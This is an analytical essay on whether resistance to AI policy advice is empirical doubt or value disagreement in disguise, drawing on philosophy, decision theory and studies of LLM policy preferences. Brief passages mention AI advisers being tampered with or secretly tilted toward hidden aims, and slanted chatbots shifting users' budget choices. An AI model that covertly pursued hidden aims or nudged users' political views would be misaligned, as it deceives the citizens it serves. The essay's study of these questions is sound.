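# Value disagreement disguised as empirical doubt about AI policy recommendations

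## Forecasts, objectives and the reasons for resisting AI advice

People who reject an AI system's policy recommendation often say they doubt its predictions, and many do. Others may largely accept the predictions but dislike the priorities behind the advice, and still express their objection as doubt about the facts. This is disguised value disagreement, whether or not they realize they are doing it. How common it is and whether anyone can detect it affect how governments should answer objections to AI advice, and how much the case for following that advice would gain from better predictions.

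Suppose a finance ministry asks an AI system how to change the income tax, and the system recommends raising the top rate and paying every household an equal share of the proceeds. A citizen reads about the plan and says, "I don't believe it will work."

Suppose the system calculates that the poorest fifth will have 6 per cent more to spend after five years, and that total output will be 1 per cent lower than without the reform. This is a forecast, a description of what will probably happen if the government adopts a policy, without a judgement of whether that is good. Someone has to decide whether the gain for the poorest fifth is worth the lost output, and whether anything else counts, such as the principle that people should keep what they earn. The objective is the rule for ranking outcomes, including which effects count and how much weight each gets. A recommendation is the policy that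 ranks highest when a forecast is combined with an objective, so a person can reject it by rejecting either one.

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) built a small-scale version of such an adviser. They simulated economies of four or ten artificial agents that gather resources, trade and build houses, and trained a "planner" to set the agents' income tax rates by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The agents differ in skill, prefer less work to more, and learn to game the tax system. The simulation supplied the forecast, and the researchers chose the objective. They tried two: an average of the agents' wellbeing that gives more weight to those with low pre-tax incomes, and the product of equality and productivity. In one layout with four agents, the learned taxes scored 8 per cent higher on the first objective and 12 per cent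 higher on the second than taxes set by a well-known formula from economic theory.

The forecast that "social welfare rises by 8 per cent" depends on the researchers' weights. Someone who rejects those weights can deny that welfare rises at all without disputing anything that happens in the simulation. There is also a good factual reason for doubt, since Zheng and colleagues warn that their conclusions are not meant for any real economy. If a ministry used this tool on actual taxpayers, a citizen would be right to distrust the numbers, whatever their views on equality.

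### Four reasons for one refusal

"I don't believe it will work" could come from any of four people.

- One thinks the forecast is wrong. High earners will work less or move their income abroad, and the poorest fifth will see nothing like 6 per cent. This is empirical doubt.
- Another accepts both figures and thinks the trade a bad one, or thinks that the state has no claim on the extra money however well it spends it. This is value disagreement: it would remain if everyone accepted the same forecast.
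- Another suspects the adviser. Whoever built or runs the system may have tilted it towards an aim that the public version leaves out.
- The last objects to who or what decides, whatever the outcome. Taxes are for citizens and their representatives to set, and a good result from a machine doesn't change that. This is a procedural objection.

Empirical doubt is hard to tell from value disagreement. Distrust and procedural objections matter because an observer can easily mistake them for either.

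Distrust is often taken for empirical doubt, and partly it is, since a biased adviser's forecasts deserve less belief. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician*, an essay on whether AI should replace elected politicians, mentions vulnerability to hacking and human manipulation as a reason to think current systems untrustworthy. Someone with that worry might be persuaded if an independent team reproduced the forecast, but might not be reassured at all by the system's accuracy last year, because someone could have tampered with it since.

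A procedural objection is more likely to be mistaken for value disagreement, because a person can accept the AI's forecast and still object. Lechterman describes one version that other philosophers have defended. It holds that people governed by policies that do not come from their own agency could reasonably feel alienated from the world those policies create, even if the policies served their interests. Someone who holds this view may weigh equality against output exactly as the AI does. So if a person still rejects the advice after a researcher has corrected all their factual beliefs, that does not yet show that they rank outcomes differently.

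Earlier research on attitudes to AI gives some reason to expect that people resist AI advice for a mixture of empirical and value-based reasons. *Conditional Values* (2026) uses a broad comparative survey to ask whether general attitudes to AI rest on beliefs about matters such as fairness, voice and institutional legitimacy. It starts from studies in which reactions to AI are not only about performance. One of them, by Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, traced resistance to medical AI partly to the perception that it neglects what is unique about each patient. A patient who says "It ignores what is special about me" may be objecting to being treated as a number, but may also be predicting a wrong diagnosis, which is an empirical doubt. Knowing the patient's broad values would not settle which is meant, since *Conditional Values* also describes favourable and unfavourable evaluators of AI within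 every cluster of values.

Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, imagine a state that uses AI to design its taxes solely to reduce economic inequality. They distinguish the harm AI does when it fails to work as advertised from the problems it causes when it works "too well". Audits and better software help with the first, but they do little for a citizen who complains that the system pursues equality to the exclusion of other political values, or that it undermines people's sense of governing themselves. A ministry that treats every objection as a doubt about accuracy will keep commissioning better models, which may not change anyone's mind.

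### Disagreement in belief and in attitude

In an essay written in 1941 and included in *Facts and Values* (1963), the American philosopher C. L. Stevenson distinguishes two kinds of disagreement. Two people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true and at least one of them wants to challenge the other's, as when doctors dispute the cause of an illness. They disagree in attitude when one favours something that the other opposes or favours less, and they are not content to let the difference stand. For example, two friends want to dine together but one dislikes the restaurant that the other prefers, though they may know all the same things about it.

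Most real arguments involve disagreement in both attitude and belief. In Stevenson's main example, a union thinks a company ought to raise wages and the company disagrees. Besides this clash of attitudes, they may also dispute how far the cost of living has risen and how much the company could pay and still make a profit. Stevenson thought that attitude dominates such an argument for two reasons, which can also help reveal a value disagreement disguised as a factual one. First, attitude determines which facts are relevant. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will dismiss the point because neither side's position depends on it. Second, attitude determines when the argument ends. Once the company comes to favour higher pay, the union stops pressing its claim about living costs, even though the two sides still disagree about it.

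The same clues apply to the tax reform. Suppose a citizen says the 6 per cent forecast is exaggerated. If they would oppose the plan just as firmly at 10 or 20 per cent, their doubt about the figure doesn't explain their opposition. If they would accept the plan at 10 per cent, the doubt matters to their decision, and a better forecast might settle the dispute.

Some remarks about attitudes are forecasts. In Stevenson's example, Mr A believes that most voters will favour a tax and Mr B believes that they won't. The two disagree in belief about other people's attitudes, but may have the same attitude to the tax themselves. When an opponent of a reform says "Nobody will stand for this", the remark is therefore ambiguous. It could be a prediction of the public's reaction, or the speaker's own dislike presented as the public's.

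Stevenson's terms do not exactly match empirical doubt and value disagreement. In his sense, anyone who opposes the reform disagrees in attitude with anyone who supports it, even if they would stop disagreeing about the reform once they agreed about its effect on jobs. He points out that attitudes often depend on beliefs. For example, a child who learns that a live coal burns no longer wants to touch it. Value disagreement is narrower, covering only the opposition that would remain if both sides shared the forecast.

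The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* describes two researchers who agree that one treatment may cure one disease and that a second treatment may cure another. They have money for only one, and they disagree about which disease to fight. Further trials of either drug might not resolve their disagreement. The entry also gives examples of attitudes shaping beliefs, such as drinkers who want one more beer and form convenient beliefs about when the pub closes. The drinkers sincerely hold these beliefs, so a value disagreement can appear as empirical doubt without anyone lying.

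Stevenson thought it logically possible for two people to share every belief, make no errors of reasoning, and still differ in attitude because of temperament, upbringing or social position. He declined to say whether this was likely in practice. He thought there was no evidence for the opposite assumption, that agreement about the facts always brings agreement about what to do, but he considered it a useful working maxim because it keeps people looking for factual differences they might otherwise miss. He also had trouble diagnosing disagreements himself. He took the moral differences between generations and communities as a sign of opposed attitudes, then conceded that different beliefs about the consequences of actions might explain them equally well. Philosophers still dispute his wider theory of moral language, but the distinction between belief and attitude does not depend on it.

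### Ends, means and machines

Lionel Robbins (1932), a British economist, made a similar division to mark out what economics can settle. He argued that analysis can often resolve political disagreements about means but not about ends, where the alternatives are "thy blood or mine" or live and let live. He imagined a committee made up of Bentham, Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation. They would probably never agree on the ethics of charging interest, but they should be able to produce at least a majority report, perhaps without Lenin's support, on what happens when the state regulates the discount rate.

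Robbins applied the same rule to his own profession. Many economists of the time argued that an extra pound means less to a rich person than to a poor one, so moving money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction. They took this as a scientific case for redistribution. Robbins replied that no observation can measure one person's satisfaction against another's. He accepted that the comparison might be a convenient convention, but said it was a value judgement that economists had mistaken for a finding. Advisers, like citizens, can therefore present value judgements as empirical claims. When an adviser presents an objective as though it were part of the forecast, a citizen who answers "that's not true" may be clumsily objecting to a real problem.

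Robbins also complained of people who would not accept economic facts. He wrote that anyone who mentioned that wages above the market level cause unemployment risked being accused of bias against the poor. He considered this proposition neutral and thought the critics were unwilling to believe it. His complaint is an early description of disguised value disagreement, but economists still argue about how many jobs a minimum wage eliminates, if any. A confident expert who attributes the public's doubt to its sympathies may be wrong about the facts.

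Robbins thought many of the most pressing political difficulties arose because people wanted incompatible things without noticing, such as cheap goods as consumers and security as producers, or fewer imports together with more trade. He allowed that some conflicts over ultimate ends might be unavoidable, but he did not think they explained most political trouble. A citizen who wants both lower taxes and more generous benefits, and therefore disbelieves every forecast, has not settled how to weigh these goals, so the AI's objective cannot contradict their weighting. Analysis can help such a person by showing what they would give up with each choice.

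In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, originally his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1969) remarks that once people agree on ends, the only questions left are about means. These questions are technical rather than political, "capable of being settled by experts or machines", like arguments between engineers or doctors. Berlin was not endorsing government by computer, because he did not expect people to agree on ends. In his view, only those who trust in some world-transforming event, such as the final triumph of reason, must believe that every moral and political problem can become a technological one.

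In that passage, Berlin was answering the objection that even a society of saintly anarchists with no conflict of ultimate purpose would still face constitutional questions. He called this a mistake. If he was right, procedural objections are either technical quibbles or disagreements about ends, and the four reasons for refusing AI advice become three. Jeremy Waldron, who later held the same Oxford chair, disagreed. According to the University of Oxford's *Professor Jeremy Waldron delivers inaugural Chichele lecture*, he found the focus on the ends of life one-sided at best, and called for more study of institutions and principles such as democracy and representation. Waldron's view is the better one for diagnosing disagreements. Two people can want the same tax outcomes and still disagree about whether a parliament or a ministry's software should choose the rates. One could call that a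 difference about ends, but the label would hide what distinguishes it, which is that no change in the predicted outcome or in the weights would remove it.

### What the thesis claims

Until recently, people who wanted humans to keep making such decisions could argue largely from accuracy, but that has become harder. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from a gap of about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion. Doubt about policy forecasts still has a basis, because forecasting a tax reform requires comparing two futures, only one of which will happen, and is therefore harder than answering tournament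 questions.

The strong version of the thesis is that most apparent empirical doubt about AI policy recommendations is value disagreement. The weak version is that some of it is, and that suitable methods can detect it. Supporting the weak version takes only clear cases and a test that identifies them. The strong version is a claim about proportions, so it needs a count across many people and policies that excludes people who are distrustful or object to the procedure. Neither Stevenson nor Robbins offers such a count. Stevenson would not guess how often people who share beliefs still disagree, and Robbins suspected that conflicting ultimate ends caused fewer quarrels than people supposed.

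## What "better outcomes" leaves open

When an AI adviser predicts that a policy will bring better outcomes, the prediction already combines how likely each outcome is with how good it would be. Decision theorists usually combine the two by calculating an expected value:

expected value of policy p = Σ P(o | p) × V(o)

The sum runs over every possible outcome o. P(o | p) is the probability of o if the government adopts policy p, and V(o) is the value of o. The probabilities come from the forecast, and the values come from the objective. The recommended policy is the one with the highest total.

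Suppose a retraining scheme has a 70 per cent chance of finding work for 10,000 people and a 30 per cent chance of finding work for nobody. A smaller scheme is certain to find work for 6,000. If every thousand jobs counts as one point, the large scheme's expected score is 7 and the small one's is 6. A more cautious government might count a complete failure as −5 instead of 0. The large scheme's expected score then falls to 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5, which is lower than the small scheme's, although no probability has changed.

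Changing the values assigned to outcomes can reverse the ranking of any two policies with different forecasts. If each outcome's value is its probability under policy P minus its probability under policy Q, then P has the higher expected value, because the difference between the two expected values is a sum of squares, which is positive whenever the forecasts differ. If the sign of every value is reversed, Q has the higher expected value. So probabilities alone, however accurate, cannot rank the policies.

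Many of those values would be perverse, such as a set that rewards unemployment. Once people rule these out, there is one exception, which analysts call dominance. If a policy does better on every effect that anyone cares about, it comes first whatever weight each effect gets. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, which is for British civil servants who compare options on several criteria, puts the check for dominance before asking decision makers for their preferences.

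Even dominance requires people to agree on which effects count and which direction is better for each. A policy that dominates another may no longer do so once another effect is counted. The tax reform described earlier raised the incomes of the poorest fifth but reduced total output, so it does not dominate the existing system. A policy that is better on average may also fail to satisfy someone who mainly fears the worst case, as with the retraining schemes.

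### Two policies and one weight

Policy A raises average income by 3 per cent and lowers the income of the poorest fifth by 1 per cent. Policy B raises average income by 1 per cent and the income of the poorest fifth by 2 per cent. Neither dominates the other. Let w be the weight on average income and 1 − w the weight on the income of the poorest fifth. Then:

score of A = 3w − (1 − w) = 4w − 1

score of B = w + 2(1 − w) = 2 − w

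A wins only if 4w − 1 is greater than 2 − w, so w must exceed 0.6. No value of w is neutral, because even choosing w = 1 means taking the view that fairness requires counting an extra pound the same whoever receives it.

Nadia and Tom accept the same forecast but want different policies because they weight average income differently. Nadia gives it a weight of 0.8, so A scores 2.2 for her and B scores 1.2. Tom gives it a weight of 0.4, so A scores 0.6 for him and B scores 1.6.

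How wrong would the 3 per cent figure have to be before either of them changed sides? British government economists call this threshold a switching value. Designing Buildings Wiki's *Switching value* quotes the Treasury's 2018 definition: the value a key input would need to take for a proposal to lose its recommendation to another option, or fail to win funding. An analyst can calculate one switching value for a whole project using the department's weights, but citizens have different weights, so their switching values differ too.

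We can find it by replacing A's 3 per cent with an unknown x. The two policies tie when wx − (1 − w) = 2 − w, which gives x = 3/w − 2.

| Weight on average income (w) | Score of A | Score of B | A wins if it raises average income by more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1% |
| 0.8 (Nadia) | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.75% |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 4% |
| 0.4 (Tom) | 0.6 | 1.6 | 5.5% |
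| 0.2 | −0.2 | 1.8 | 13% |

Nadia backs A unless its effect on average income falls below 1.75 per cent. If a new study cut the estimate to 1.5 per cent, she would switch to B, so doubt about the forecast could change her decision. Tom would switch to A only if the effect exceeded 5.5 per cent, so proof that the true figure is 3 per cent would not change his mind. He may say he doubts the 3 per cent figure, and his doubt may be sincere and even correct, but he would oppose A just as much if he believed it.

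Evidence could still change Tom's mind, because his objection depends heavily on what happens to the poorest fifth. He would prefer A if it raised their income by more than about 0.67 per cent instead of lowering it by 1 per cent. Their income would have to fall by more than 6 per cent for Nadia to abandon A on those grounds. A ministry that hopes to persuade Tom should therefore check its estimate for the poorest households instead of defending its estimate of average income. He and Nadia disagree about values, but a different forecast could still lead them to the same policy.

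### Weights inside the statistics

Official statistics have weights built into them, although the example treats "average income" and "the income of the poorest fifth" as plain facts. The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2023), in *Social Science, Policy and Democracy*, identifies four kinds of value disagreement over a social indicator and begins with British inflation figures.

The Office for National Statistics bases its Consumer Prices Index (CPI) on a basket of 700 goods. The headline figure weights each household by its share of total spending, so it responds more to what richer households buy. Anti-poverty campaigners complain that the CPI understates the rise in living costs for the poorest. They say the basket has too few of the items that poor households rely on, such as supermarket own-brand products, and that smaller price rises on the things richer households buy can mask larger rises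 on those items. Publishing separate figures for different groups can help reveal those larger rises, but only if the basket includes the items.

Disagreements about concepts are about what to measure. The "cost of living" could mean the cost of what people buy or the cost of meeting their basic needs. Two people who choose different meanings can agree on every price and still disagree about how much the cost of living has risen.

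People can also disagree about how to compare different kinds of effect, which Thoma calls disagreement about commensuration. A price index has to put a rise in the price of bread and a fall in the price of televisions on one scale. A policy adviser may have to do the same with cleaner air and shorter hospital waits.

Once effects are on one scale, someone must decide how much weight to give each, especially when they fall on different people. People can disagree about these weights, such as w in the two-policy example, and this is disagreement about aggregation.

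Finally, people may agree on what poverty or inflation is and how to measure it, but disagree about how much it matters compared with other goals. Thoma calls this a disagreement about priorities. An opponent of policy A might accept both income figures and their weights, and still think carbon emissions should decide the matter.

The method of aggregation can change the answer to a question that looks purely factual. Suppose an economy has two households, a richer one that spends £900 a week and a poorer one that spends £300, and a policy would lower the richer household's living costs by 1 per cent and raise the poorer one's by 2 per cent. A price index weighted by spending would fall by 0.25 per cent, while an index that counts the households equally would rise by 0.5 per cent. A minister could say that the policy reduces prices and a campaigner could say that it raises them, each citing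 a correct calculation.

The 3 per cent in policy A has the same ambiguity if it means income after inflation, because the adviser needs a price index to calculate it. Someone who says "I doubt the 3 per cent" may be objecting to the index. Some philosophers take value-laden concepts like these as evidence that nobody can fully separate facts from values.

Thoma expects disagreement to grow as an indicator combines more people and more kinds of effect, since each step requires another value judgement. Anna Alexandrova calls the most aggregated indicators "master numbers", single measures intended to show how good a policy is overall. Some researchers want to use average life satisfaction this way. An AI recommendation also ranks whole policies, so it requires every value judgement that a master number does, even if the system never displays a total.

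Thoma also counts self-interest as a source of value disagreement. A pensioner who wants pensioners to count for more is disagreeing about aggregation, whether out of principle or for personal gain. Official indicators can also leave people with unequal evidence, because those who share the values built into an indicator can quote it in debate, while others may have only anecdotes. Thoma proposes publishing several measures or letting users adjust the weights.

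Governments already choose such weights. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British guide to appraising public projects, includes distributional effects in a proposal's social value and defines value for money as a "balanced judgement". Some of the weights are explicit numbers. To compare benefits today with benefits to a wealthier future population, HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* uses a figure for how quickly the value of extra spending falls as people get richer. It cites estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5, and adopts 1.0. An extra pound to someone with a fifth as much to spend is worth five times as much at 1.0, about eight times as much at 1.3, and about eleven times as much at 1.5. Robbins would have said that no observation could justify any of these comparisons between people.

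Another approach is to ask the public. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, surveyed a representative sample of 2,068 people in the UK about how to weigh gains in life satisfaction. The median respondent valued a one-unit improvement for the least satisfied people about twice as much as the same improvement for the most satisfied. This gives an adviser a defensible number, but people who favor a higher or lower weight would still have reason to object to the resulting advice.

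### The weights in AI advice

An AI system that recommends policies has to resolve the same tradeoffs, usually without anyone having written down the weights. Researchers have tried to infer these weights from the systems' choices. In the clearest design, they tell the system what each policy will do, so its own forecasts cannot explain its answer.

Chupilkin (2025), in *Left Leaning Models*, did this with large language models. Chupilkin asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to act as a minister or central bank governor and score a proposed policy from 0 (certain rejection) to 100 (certain adoption). The five proposals were a fiscal stimulus, an interest-rate decision, trade liberalisation, a tax reform and a regulatory reform. Each came with forecasts of seven outcomes, and each outcome had a higher and a lower version. The combinations produced 640 scenarios, and Chupilkin ran each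 100 times.

High unemployment lowered the average score by about 16 points, greater inequality and greater environmental harm by about 14 each, and a higher risk of financial instability by about 13. High public debt lowered it by 9 and high inflation by 7. Higher growth raised it by only 3. Chupilkin then ran the fiscal stimulus scenarios on four larger or rival models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Unemployment had the largest effect on all four, ranging from 12 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 42 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

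These figures depend on how large Chupilkin made each change, so they are not weights per unit. The "lower" growth forecast was still 0.5 percentage points better than the baseline, and the "higher" one was 2 points better. The gap between high and low inflation was 3 percentage points, and the gap in public debt was at least 30 per cent of national income. Dividing each effect by the size of the change gives roughly 2 score points for each percentage point of growth, 2.4 for each point of inflation and at most 0.3 for each point of debt. On that basis, growth matters almost as much as inflation, and debt drops from well above growth to far below it. Environmental harm can't be compared this way, because the prompt didn't specify how much emissions and pollution would increase or decrease.

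The finding about growth did not hold in a December 2025 revision of the paper, where Chupilkin lists high growth among the models' strongest preferences, along with low unemployment and low inequality. Low inflation and low debt still rank lower. The revision also reports loss aversion, meaning that the models react more strongly to losses than to equal gains. This may help explain the change, since the original scenarios never included a fall in growth.

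Even this design does not isolate values perfectly. A model may associate high unemployment with crime or illness that the prompt doesn't mention, so part of the 16 points could reflect an unstated forecast. The weights also depended on the model's role. The penalty for high inflation was about 13 points when the model acted as a central bank governor, and 5 or 6 when it acted as a minister. A human official might well make the same adjustment, but the difference means there is no single inflation weight to report.

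In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) used a less controlled task that was closer to a finance ministry's work. They gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 the total social budgets of Spain and Germany, described each country's main problems, and asked the models to divide each total among twelve areas of spending. Each model produced six budgets per country.

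On average, the models gave pensions and older people about 15 per cent in Spain and 14 per cent in Germany, compared with a real share in Europe of 40 to 45 per cent. They gave housing more than four times its usual share, and employment about twice. The models also differed a good deal from one another. In Spain, Claude gave pensions 26 per cent and GPT-4o only 8 per cent. Only Claude's priorities changed much between the countries, with pensions first in Spain and health first in Germany.

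The comparison with real budgets exaggerates some of these gaps, because the twelve areas include education, justice and the environment, while the reference figures leave almost nothing for them. If we count only the five areas for which the paper gives average shares for both the models and real budgets, the gap in pensions is still large, at about a quarter of the models' spending and about half of real spending. But health, which the paper describes as underfunded by about a third, gets nearly the same share in both.

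The pension gap is also hard to interpret. Governments spend so much on pensions partly because they have promised to pay them. A model might allocate less to pensions because it gives less weight to older people, fails to account for those promises, or predicts that spending on housing would do more good. The prompts mentioned housing shortages in both countries, which may have led the models to allocate more to housing. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suspect that the models reflect what people talk about rather than what governments pay for. That is plausible, but the task asked for budgets without giving the effects of each option, so the results cannot show whether a model gave less weight to older people or predicted those effects poorly.

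Such leanings could affect users. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán describe experiments by Fisher and colleagues in which participants divided a budget among four government sectors before and after talking to a chatbot with a liberal or conservative slant. Participants' allocations moved towards the chatbot's slant, even when that slant conflicted with their original preferences.

### Do newer models have the same priorities?

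Chupilkin's models date from 2024, and even the 2026 budget study used some older ones. Tests suggest that newer systems choose consistently within a task but show different priorities across tasks.

The best evidence of consistency comes from *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which presented seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, with pairs of policy outcomes and fitted rankings to their choices. The rankings correctly predicted about 92 per cent of the choices that the researchers had held back. A model that chose at random, or changed its priorities from one question to the next, could not produce such a result. But a model could be this consistent whatever its priorities were, including if they matched Nadia's or Tom's.

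Studies conflict on whether AI models favour equality. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), researchers in the US Federal Reserve system, had models play games in which one player divides a sum of money. Most models favoured equal splits, and their estimated dislike of inequality was stronger than that of people in similar experiments. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) tested models including GPT-5-High and Gemini 2.5 Pro as distributors of a society's resources. These models generally favoured total benefit over equality, often with severely unequal results.

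The difference in tasks may explain some of this. An equal split of a sum of money is easy to defend because it doesn't reduce the total. When some recipients can make more of a resource than others, dividing it equally lowers the total. Both projects also found that the models' choices were easy to shift. Cook and colleagues shifted them by hiding the social context of the games, and *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* did so by limiting the models' reasoning or exposing them to persuasion.

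*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that models' preferences among countries change with the setting in which they are used. It questions earlier work by Mazeika and colleagues, who treated a model's "exchange rates", such as how many American lives it counts as equal to one Japanese life, as stable properties. A ministry therefore could not look up a system's exchange rates before buying it. It would have to test the system with the prompts and documents its own staff would use.

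Broader political tests mostly find that models lean left. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models on 20 scenarios that forced them to choose between conflicting loyalties, and all but Grok leaned left. *POW* (2025) found that later models from most providers were further left and more liberal than earlier ones. These labels are too coarse to determine the weight in the two-policy example. For example, the models in the Spanish and German study did not spend generously on pensions, although one might expect a left-leaning adviser to do so.

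A model's priorities in personal matters also don't settle what it will recommend for a country. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of life stories. The model valued several features of a life similarly to the people, and its choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. But in *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that three models consistently favoured exploration and personal growth over kindness and connection when given dilemmas from Reddit advice forums. Neither result shows how a model would weigh the income of the poorest fifth against average income.

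### Taking the weights from citizens

An adviser could avoid imposing its own priorities by asking for the user's. Models can respond strongly to stated priorities. Miyazaki and Hall asked five models which party fictional Japanese voters should support, and repeated this with the most powerful models available in March 2026. A voter's stated policy positions moved the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while demographic details moved them by no more than 7.

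But the advice depended on more than the voter's positions. When voters held left-leaning views, all five original models converged on the Japanese Communist Party, even though other parties held identical positions on the relevant issues. Miyazaki and Hall trace this to the information available to the models. A voter could describe their priorities accurately and still receive advice that depended on which party's material was easier to find.

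It is also unclear whether an adviser should follow what people say they want or what would be good for them. Political theorists distinguish between a delegate, who votes as constituents would, and a trustee, who uses independent judgement about their interests. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two roles using GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. The researchers generated 100 fictional American voters and had each model vote on a series of policies on their behalf.

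As a delegate, the model predicted how the voter would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how much a "yes" and a "no" would benefit the voter, on a scale from 0 to 100. In one version it gave separate estimates for the short and long term, and the researchers combined them with a weight α:

benefit of a vote = α × short-term benefit + (1 − α) × long-term benefit

Suppose the model estimates a short-term benefit of 40 and a long-term benefit of 70 for "yes", and 60 and 50 for "no". The trustee votes "yes" if α is below 0.5 and "no" if it is above. As with policies A and B, the estimates alone do not determine the vote.

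Fulay and colleagues also asked each model, without mentioning a voter, whether a policy would benefit society, and called the answer its default position. On contested policies, giving more weight to the long term moved the trustee's votes towards that default. GPT-4o's votes matched its default 63 per cent of the time as a delegate and 83 per cent as a trustee. Across the four models, support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 per cent.

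The change was largest for Republican voters. On contested policies, the models voted in line with their own defaults on only 19 per cent of these voters' ballots when acting as delegates, but on 62 per cent when acting as trustees focused on the long term. For Democrats the share fell slightly, from 92 to 86 per cent. For voters earning less than $50,000 it rose from 54 to 76 per cent.

One argument for the trustee is that some people misjudge what a policy will do for them, and a good adviser might correct the mistake. On policies with strong expert agreement, the trustee usually moved votes towards the experts' view. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. But the voters were fictional, so Fulay and colleagues could not check whether the delegates predicted real votes, or whether anyone would have been better off with the trustee's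 choice.

The formula also makes the trustee's values look more visible than they are. A user can see and change α, but the model's estimates of benefit combine predictions about what will happen with judgements about how much each result matters to the voter. When a Republican's vote changes, the reason could be a forecast about wages, a judgement that wages matter more than national identity, or both.

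The forecasts may have a political lean. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026), most of the models tested were more accurate about economic effects when the true answer matched what supporters of government intervention expect. A conservative who says "I don't trust its numbers" may dislike such a model's priorities and also be right to distrust its numbers.

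## How a dispute over priorities comes to be voiced as doubt about facts

If Tom, from the two-policy example, tells the ministry only that its 3 per cent figure is too optimistic, he is disguising a value disagreement.

An objection is a value disagreement disguised as empirical doubt if it meets three conditions. The person presents it as doubt about the forecast. They would still reject the recommendation if they accepted the forecast, since the predicted figure falls short of their switching value, the level at which they would change their mind. And they would reject it because they rank outcomes differently from the adviser, not because they distrust the adviser or object to a machine setting taxes.

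### Pretext, coherence and ambiguity

Disagreement about values is disguised as doubt about facts in three ways. One is strategic pretext, in which the speaker knows that the factual objection is not the real one. Suppose an AI system recommends charging drivers to enter a city centre and predicts that traffic will fall by 15 per cent. The head of a motorists' group thinks roads should be free to use, but most councillors don't, so the group hires a consultant to find faults in the traffic model. The Fallacy Files, a website about errors in reasoning, discusses a similar case. Someone who thinks sex is only for procreation within marriage tells a less religious audience that condoms sometimes fail, but would oppose condoms even if they never did. The site points out that no rule of logic requires people to argue from the reasons that persuaded them. The argument about failure rates may be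 good, and it misleads only if the audience concludes that a better condom would end the objection.

In moral coherence, the speaker's factual beliefs have shifted to fit their values. Suppose an AI system recommends giving clean needles to people who inject drugs, and predicts fewer HIV infections as a result. A citizen thinks the state should not help anyone take drugs, and over the years has also come to believe that needle exchanges attract dealers and prevent hardly any infections. When asked why they oppose the recommendation, the citizen sincerely answers that it would prevent few infections.

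A dispute over priorities can sound like doubt about facts, even if nobody's beliefs have shifted, because two people use a word such as "works" or "better" for different objectives. Suppose a ministry's AI system recommends supervised community work instead of short prison sentences, and predicts that the share of offenders convicted again within two years will fall from 50 to 45 per cent. A citizen replies that community sentences don't work. The ministry takes this as a claim about reconviction, but the citizen means that these sentences punish people less than they deserve, which could be true even if the prediction is correct.

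Asking what "works" means can quickly clear up an ambiguity. It helps much less when the doubt is a pretext, because the speaker has a reason to hide the real objection, or when it comes from moral coherence, because the speaker sincerely believes the forecast is the problem.

### How beliefs come to fit values

Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, explain how a moral objection can turn into doubt about facts. A person has a quick, intuitive feeling that an act is wrong, then learns that it would do some good. The conflict is uncomfortable, and because moral intuitions are hard to change, the person's beliefs about costs and benefits usually change instead. The person becomes a little more doubtful about the benefits and a little more worried about the costs, until the act also seems unlikely to work.

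People can adjust their factual beliefs to fit their moral views even when the case is imaginary. In one thought experiment, pushing a large man off a footbridge would stop a runaway trolley and save several other people. Compared with participants who thought pushing him was acceptable, those who thought it was wrong also thought his body was less likely to stop the trolley and expected him to suffer more. A policy forecast leaves at least as much room for this kind of adjustment, because nobody can check it for years.

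The psychologists Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto published the best-known studies of the pattern in 2013. Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'* describes one in which 1,567 visitors to a moral psychology website judged capital punishment, the forceful interrogation of terrorism suspects, embryonic stem cell research and the promotion of condoms in sex education. They rated from one to seven how wrong each practice was and how wrong it would be even if it achieved its aims, then answered questions about its likely benefits and drawbacks.

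On all four issues, people who thought a practice was inherently wrong also expected it to do less good and more harm. For example, the more strongly people thought condom education would be wrong even if it prevented pregnancy and disease, the less they believed that condoms prevented either. *What is right is right* (Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, 2018) describes the correlations as moderate to strong. Liu and colleagues report the same pattern for global warming, marijuana, vegetarianism, casual sex and same-sex marriage.

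These results are correlational, so they can't show that values shaped the beliefs. People might condemn a practice because they think it does harm. Asking whether the practice would be wrong "even if" it worked should rule out that explanation, but some people may ignore the condition and express their dislike. People could also get both their moral view and the factual beliefs that go with it from a political party or a church.

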